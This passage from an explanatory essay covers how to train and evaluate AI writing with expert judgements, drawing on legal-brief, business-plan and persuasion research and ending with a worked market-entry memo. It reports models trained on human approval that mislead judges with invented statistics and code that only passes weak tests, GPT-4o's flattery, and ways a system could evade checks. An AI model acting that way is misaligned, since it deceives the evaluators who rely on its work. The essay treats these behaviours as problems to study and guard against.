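The ten comparisons provide at most ten bits of information. If an editor changes eight words in a 300-word paragraph, identifying those eight could take about 50 bits, not counting their replacements. A new 450-word excerpt contains more than 2,000 bits, by Claude Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per letter, but most of those bits describe what happens in the story, not why it is good. Edits also contain some noise, since another editor would have changed different words. Still, every edit marks something an expert thought worth changing, so edits probably provide the most information about quality per hour.

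Comparisons have a different advantage because people can recognise better work than they can produce. An editor can pick out a brilliant ending to the library story from eight drafts even if she could never have written it. A model trained on her choices can therefore learn to write better endings than she could, as long as it sometimes produces such endings and she recognises them.

Imitation trains a model to write like its teacher. The model may write better than many individual writers, as the fine-tuned models did, because its teacher was better than those writers. Training on edits can improve its writing only as much as an editor can improve a given draft, which usually means better sentences with the same plot. RL-XAR uses experts' work to evaluate new attempts, so its writer model can score higher than the experts on their own rubrics. But the rubrics were tuned only to rank expert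 text above the model's, so a higher score doesn't show that the model writes better than the experts.

Evaluation can add a lot to imitation. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, first learned to imitate strong players' moves, then became much stronger by playing against itself. This worked because the rules of Go determine who has won. Legal briefs have no such rule, so a model can improve on the experts it imitates only as far as lawyers can tell which of two excellent briefs is better.

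A law firm can use all three kinds of data in turn. It can fine-tune a model on its best past briefs to get rid of the chatbot style, then have lawyers correct the model's drafts and train a reward model on the original and corrected versions. Once most drafts need few corrections, the partners' time is better spent comparing drafts than correcting them.

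## Judging work whose quality does not show on reading

A partner who compares two summary-judgment briefs can see which one is clearer and better organised. But she may not notice that the more elegant brief relies on a case that decided the opposite of what the brief claims, unless she looks up the case. If she prefers that brief, a reward model trained on her choice learns her mistake, and a better learning method would make the model reproduce the mistake more accurately.

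How much a reader can see depends on the kind of work:

| Work | Visible on reading | Takes checking | Only time shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary-judgment brief | Clarity, order of the arguments | Whether the cited cases and evidence support the claims, what the brief left out | How the court rules |
| Market-entry memo | A clear recommendation, a discussion of alternatives | Market figures, arithmetic, missing competitors | What rivals do, whether the plan works |
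| Short story | Nearly everything | Historical details, whether the plot is borrowed | Whether people still read it in twenty years |

The problem is therefore much worse for briefs and memos than for fiction. Comparing experts' verdicts with what happened later could show how much the experts miss, but the comparison is hard to interpret for both briefs and memos.

### Do better briefs win?

Tippett, Alexander and colleagues (2022), in *Does Lawyering Matter?*, trained software to predict from a brief's text whether the side that filed it would win. They drew a random sample of American federal employment cases from 2007 to 2018 and used the 444 in which the judge had granted or refused summary judgment in full. The employer had asked for summary judgment in 98 per cent of these cases, and judges granted 76 per cent of the requests.

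The researchers scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

| Basis for the prediction | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Which side filed the brief, and nothing else | 0.481 |
| Best combination of citation measures, all briefs | 0.477 |
| Citation measures, only briefs opposing summary judgment | 0.189 |
| Citation measures, only briefs requesting it | 0.177 |
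| Most predictive feature of style (hedging words such as "however") | 0.061 |

Tippett and colleagues suggest that good lawyering may depend mainly on good legal research, because citations predicted the results much better than style did. But always predicting a win for the side that requested summary judgment would have done as well as the best citation model. The model's predictions may have rested largely on which side wrote each brief. Employers and employees tend to cite different cases, and one of the model's measures was the success rate of similar briefs from the same side.

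The figures for each side separately are more informative, and they are low. If wins and losses were equally common, a coefficient of 0.18 would mean predicting about 59 per cent of results correctly.

Even that modest figure doesn't show that citing the right cases wins motions. One of the most predictive citations was *Hawkins v. PepsiCo*, which held that a personality conflict can be a legitimate reason for firing someone. An employer's lawyer can use it well only if there was such a conflict, so the citation may reflect a strong case, a diligent lawyer or both. Tippett and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two, and they had no data on how individual judges tend to rule. They also left out motions that judges granted only in part, which probably removed many of the close cases where a better brief could have changed the outcome.

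Evidence on writing style is mixed. *Words Count* (Spencer, 2018) found that more readable briefs were significantly more likely to win summary judgment, especially in federal courts, but average sentence length did not predict the outcome in the employment cases. Neither result tests an expert's opinion of a brief, though an earlier study described by Tippett and colleagues comes closer. The law professor Scott Moss read 102 briefs by employees opposing a particular defence and found that more than a tenth contained little or no research relevant to the case. He concluded that poor briefs were a good predictor of losing. An expert reader can evidently recognise very bad work, but that is much easier than choosing between two competent briefs.

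US Supreme Court Justice Harry Blackmun privately graded the lawyers who argued before him. *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court* (Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs, 2006) compared his grades with the justices' votes and found that the side with the better grade was more likely to win votes. Corley's *Does Quality Matter?* used the same collection of cases and added the written briefs for 489 of them. The grades still strongly predicted the votes, but a writing-quality score from the editing program BriefCatch did not. Briefs that cited more Supreme Court precedents did better.

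Blackmun knew the cases when he graded the lawyers, and he may have thought an argument was good because he agreed with it, so we can't safely conclude that an expert's judgement of quality predicts results and a program's doesn't. *More on the persuasiveness of oral arguments* (2012), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, quotes Johnson and colleagues' reply to a similar objection, which was that the Supreme Court takes difficult cases in which neither side clearly has the better position. That only partly answers the objection, because a case can divide lower courts and still look one-sided to a particular justice.

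For these reasons, Yang and colleagues decided not to test their lawyers by asking which of two briefs had come from the winning side. A lawyer could do well on that test by spotting the stronger case, or do badly despite being an excellent judge of briefs. A better experiment would give former judges the same evidence and the same opposing brief, then vary at random which of two briefs they read for the other side. If one brief won more often, the facts of the case couldn't explain the difference. The experiment would still measure only what persuades judges, so the researchers would also have to check whether the winning brief described the law correctly.

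### Do better plans succeed?

Investors' judgements of business plans have an even weaker record. In 2019 the economists David McKenzie and Dario Sansone reported that judges' scores in a Nigerian business-plan competition were uncorrelated with the entrants' business survival, employment, sales and profits three years later. In 2014 William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf reported that partners' scores at one large venture capital firm, given at the time of investment, had a correlation of only about 0.1 with how the investments turned out.

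Both results probably understate what the experts knew, because weak plans had already dropped out and the remaining ones are harder to tell apart. A venture capital firm doesn't invest in the companies it likes least, so nobody can see how those would have done with its money.

Experts also judge quality better in some fields than in others. Erin Scott, Pian Shu and Roman Lubynsky (2020) studied several hundred new ventures that sought mentors at MIT. Experienced founders, executives and investors read short descriptions of the ventures and said which ones interested them. Their interest predicted which ventures would reach the market in research-intensive fields such as medical devices, but not in fields such as consumer products and software. An expert may be able to tell from a description whether a medical device is likely to work, whereas the success of a phone app depends more on how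 future customers respond. If so, strategists will be better at judging whether a company can get a licence in a new country than whether people there will like its product.

A low correlation doesn't prove that the experts were poor judges, because luck limits how well anyone can predict the results. Suppose half of a set of plans each have a 60 per cent chance of success and the other half a 40 per cent chance. Even if a judge knew every plan's chance, their ratings would have a correlation of only 0.2 with the results. If you took one plan from each half and only one succeeded, it would be the weaker plan 31 per cent of the time. The three investors in the earlier comparison with Gemini could therefore differ in luck as much as in skill.

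Luck heavily affects whether an individual plan succeeds, so a model trained on such outcomes would learn largely from noise. Training on experts' opinions avoids that noise but teaches the model what experts find convincing, which may have little to do with whether plans work.

### Training a model to convince

Researchers can measure this danger by using questions that have an answer key and hiding the answers from the judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) did this with reading comprehension and programming. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and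 they could write tests and run it.

The researchers then trained the models by reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they used two reward models in separate runs, one trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

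| Task and reward | Judges' error rate before training | After | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but that work was hardly more often correct. In the first reading run, the judges ended up doing worse than chance.

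The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained models' output. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. But the work had changed in ways that meant their usual checks no longer worked. The trained reading model invented more believable statistics and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. The programs became harder to read, so the programmers had to rely on tests, and incorrect programs could pass every test they wrote.

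When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correct answers, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less. The problem therefore came from rewards based on what people could see, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment has important limits. Both models had seven billion parameters and are now very old. The researchers designed the programming reward to imitate careless checking, so it isn't surprising that the model learned to get past careless checkers. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens and would take a quarter of an hour to read properly, so people who have three minutes are judging mostly by how the argument sounds.

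But paid experts often judge quickly too. The median lawyer in JudgmentBench took under two minutes to compare two legal documents. Careful verdicts don't guarantee a reliable reward model either. In the first reading run, the reward model learned from people who had no time limit, yet training against it still produced more convincing wrong answers.

Something similar happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its tests with users had looked good, but some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The case shows how a company can mistake a measured increase in approval for an improvement, though it wasn't a controlled experiment.

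### An AI that out-argues champion debaters

Today's models are far more persuasive than those in Wen's experiment. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested current models against skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

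The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, received about eight hours' pay for research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. After the debaters were coached with the AI that had beaten them, it still led by 4.1 points. The gap disappeared only when the researchers restricted the AI to the debaters' speed and length, which cut its average message from 294 words to 55.

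The experts in these experiments did the persuading, so the results don't show that an AI can talk an expert into a wrong verdict. The people they persuaded were members of the public discussing political questions, most of which have no correct answer. Nobody gave these people source documents or paid them to find mistakes. A litigator who checks a brief against the record is in a much stronger position.

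A litigator who doesn't check is in a weaker position, though, and some of the results apply to her. Whether people felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. Across the groups, the number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Knowing more about the topic helped only a little, reducing the AI's lead over the human persuaders from 7.0 points to 5.4.

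The link between claims and persuasion comes from comparing 13 groups that also differed in other ways. The limit on the AI changed its speed, the length of its responses and the number of claims at once, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered. But the result fits what happened when lawyers compared legal documents of different lengths. A longer memo has room for more claims, and a rater without time to check them may count them in its favour.

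Simply waiting before judging is unlikely to help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had faded at least as much, so the delay had weakened both without favouring either.

### Time, sources and separate fact checks

Software cannot yet reliably detect a misleading answer from the activity inside the model that wrote it, so people have to check the work itself. Wen and colleagues tried a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did little better than guessing on their own programming model.

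The simplest way to help raters is to give them more time, provided they also have the sources. People who read the reading-comprehension passages without a time limit answer more than 90 per cent of the questions correctly. More time helps much less without the sources. A strategist who rereads a memo for an hour can't discover that its market figure is wrong if the survey it came from isn't attached.

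Verifying all 40 citations in a brief takes nearly seven hours if each takes ten minutes. Checking ten at random would have a 70 per cent chance of catching at least one error if four of the 40 were misread, but only a 25 per cent chance if just one was. It's better to check the citations the main argument depends on first, then sample from the rest.

Preferably, one person should check the facts and another should give the overall verdict, because a rater who already admires a brief may read the cited case generously. If a junior lawyer checks the citations first, the partner can compare the two briefs knowing which claims have failed. Even if a language model does the checking, a person should read the decisive cases in full, because an accurate quotation can come from a dissenting opinion.

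Omissions are harder to find because they aren't on the page. Tippett and colleagues propose a public tool that would show judges and their clerks which cases similar briefs usually cite, so they could notice if one was missing. A law firm could do the same with its old briefs. A strategist can list the main risks before reading a memo and then check which ones it leaves out.

### Critics and opponents

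A language model can also write a critique of a document before the expert judges it. At OpenAI in 2022, William Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people find about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to criticise programs. Reviewers preferred its critiques of naturally occurring errors to human ones 63 per cent of the time. The model also reported problems that did not exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone.

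Those experiments involved short summaries and code, where a reader can confirm a flaw quickly. A critic that says a market-entry memo "underestimates competition" is giving another opinion, and the strategist may accept it because it sounds rigorous. Organisers can require critics to cite either a passage and the document that contradicts it, or a missing fact and where to find it. They can also test a critic by planting a few errors in good memos, then counting how many it finds and how many faults it reports in passages that are fine.

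Another possibility is to have two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people judged debates about stories that the models could read but they couldn't. The judges answered questions about the stories correctly 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. Making the debaters more persuasive tended to make the judges more accurate. Wen and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, but the judges in that study heard only one side, with no opponent trying to expose false claims.

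The debaters could also quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some text they could trust. In an earlier experiment with similar questions, Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave people a single argument for each of two answers, and this didn't improve their accuracy. Opposing arguments therefore seem to help only under certain conditions, which probably include a chance for debaters to reply to each other and a way to verify quotations.

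Courts judge a brief partly by how well it holds up against the other side's reply. A partner comparing two drafts of a summary-judgment brief could do something similar by having a model write the other side's best reply to each, with links to the cases, and then seeing which draft holds up better. The same model should write both replies at the same length, or the comparison may favor the draft that faced the weaker reply.

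Debate is less useful for a strategy memo's predictions. Two models can argue about whether a rival will cut its prices, but the evidence that would settle the question doesn't exist yet. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that few experiments had tested any of these aids on subtle errors likely to mislead people. A developer who wants to use one of them in training should test it on the output of a model already trained for human approval, because mistakes from earlier in training are easier to catch.

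### Recording predictions

Some claims can't be checked now but can be scored later, if the writer states them precisely. "Rivals may respond aggressively" can't be scored, because it is true whatever happens. The writer could instead give a 30 per cent chance that the largest rival will cut its list price by at least 5 per cent before 1 March 2028, and that forecast would score better or worse depending on whether the cut happened.

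A common way to score such a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

This formula rewards honesty about uncertainty. If an event has a 70 per cent chance, a forecaster who says 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.21, while one who claims to be certain it will happen can expect 0.30, and lower is better. An expert reading their memos might well find the certain one more convincing.

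The forecasts in one memo show very little about the writer's forecasting skill. If someone makes 20 independent forecasts of 70 per cent and every probability is right, anywhere from 10 to 18 of the events (50 to 90 per cent) could reasonably happen. With 200 such forecasts, the expected range narrows to about 64 to 76 per cent. A consultancy can collect that many over several years, or much sooner if it asks each memo's writer for ten forecasts. Forecasting skill is worth looking for, since research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues shows that some people, known as superforecasters, consistently beat others in prediction tournaments.

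Slow results are a serious obstacle in training, because a developer can't wait a year to score each draft. The developer could instead give the model documents from several years ago and score its forecasts against what followed. But if the model's training text included later news, the model might reproduce the result from that text instead of forecasting it. The test is fair only if the events happened after the text was collected.

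### Taking a market-entry memo apart

In an invented case, a company that makes child seats for bicycles is deciding whether to enter Poland. An AI system writes this summary:

> Polish shops sold 400,000 child seats last year, and two brands made 70 per cent of those sales. Our current safety certificate is valid there. We don't expect the larger brand to cut its prices in our first year. At €60 a seat, we should sell 20,000 and cover our fixed costs of €300,000. We recommend launching in March 2027 instead of waiting a year for our German warehouse to open.

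It reads well. It is short and specific, and it even considers an alternative. A strategist who compared it with a vaguer memo would probably choose it. The company instead divides it into parts:

| Part of the memo | What the company does with it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Market size and the two brands' share | Looks them up in the industry survey | Correct |
| Safety certificate is valid | Asks its lawyer | Correct |
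| Sales of 20,000 cover fixed costs | Recalculates with the unit cost in its accounts | Wrong |
| Larger brand won't cut prices | Turns it into a dated forecast | Known in March 2028 |
| Company will sell 20,000 seats | Turns it into a dated forecast | Known in March 2028, if it launches |
| Launching now is better than waiting | Leaves it to experts | A judgement |

According to the accounts, each seat costs €48 to make and deliver. The company therefore earns €12 a seat, and selling 20,000 brings in €240,000, which is €60,000 short of breaking even. To break even it would have to sell 25,000, or just over 6 per cent of the market. The memo didn't give the unit cost, so even a careful reader couldn't have found the mistake from the memo alone.

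A critic with access to the company's interview notes then finds that the memo left out an important contract. The biggest chain of bicycle shops has an exclusive deal with one of the two leading brands until 2028. The memo's sentence about market share was accurate, but the contract makes that share hard to take away.

Next, the company asks the system for probabilities. The system gives an 80 per cent chance that the larger brand's list price on 1 March 2028 will be at least 95 per cent of its price a year earlier. It also gives a 35 per cent chance that the company will sell 25,000 seats in its first year if it launches in March 2027. The price forecast is more useful for evaluating the system, because the company can score it even if it stays out of Poland.

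The company still has to decide whether to launch now or wait. Waiting would cut delivery costs and bring the launch closer to the end of the exclusive contract, while launching now might give the company a head start on other newcomers. The company sends several strategists the corrected facts, the forecasts, and equally long cases for launching now and for waiting. The strategists may still disagree, perhaps partly because they have different views on how long the company can afford to lose money, but they will no longer disagree because only some of them noticed the arithmetic.

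If the company also wants to train the system, it can give a memo no reward when a central fact is wrong and use the strategists' comparisons to rank the rest. The forecasts can't be checked in time for that, but they can show which strategists and systems to trust next time.

The system could learn to get around these checks by making fewer checkable claims. For example, a memo describing the Polish market as "substantial" and the competition as "manageable" contains no figures to check. The request should therefore require a market size with its source, a break-even calculation and the main reason not to enter the market. The company should also choose the forecast questions and put the same ones to every system it compares. Otherwise, a system could earn an excellent Brier score by forecasting only near-certain events.
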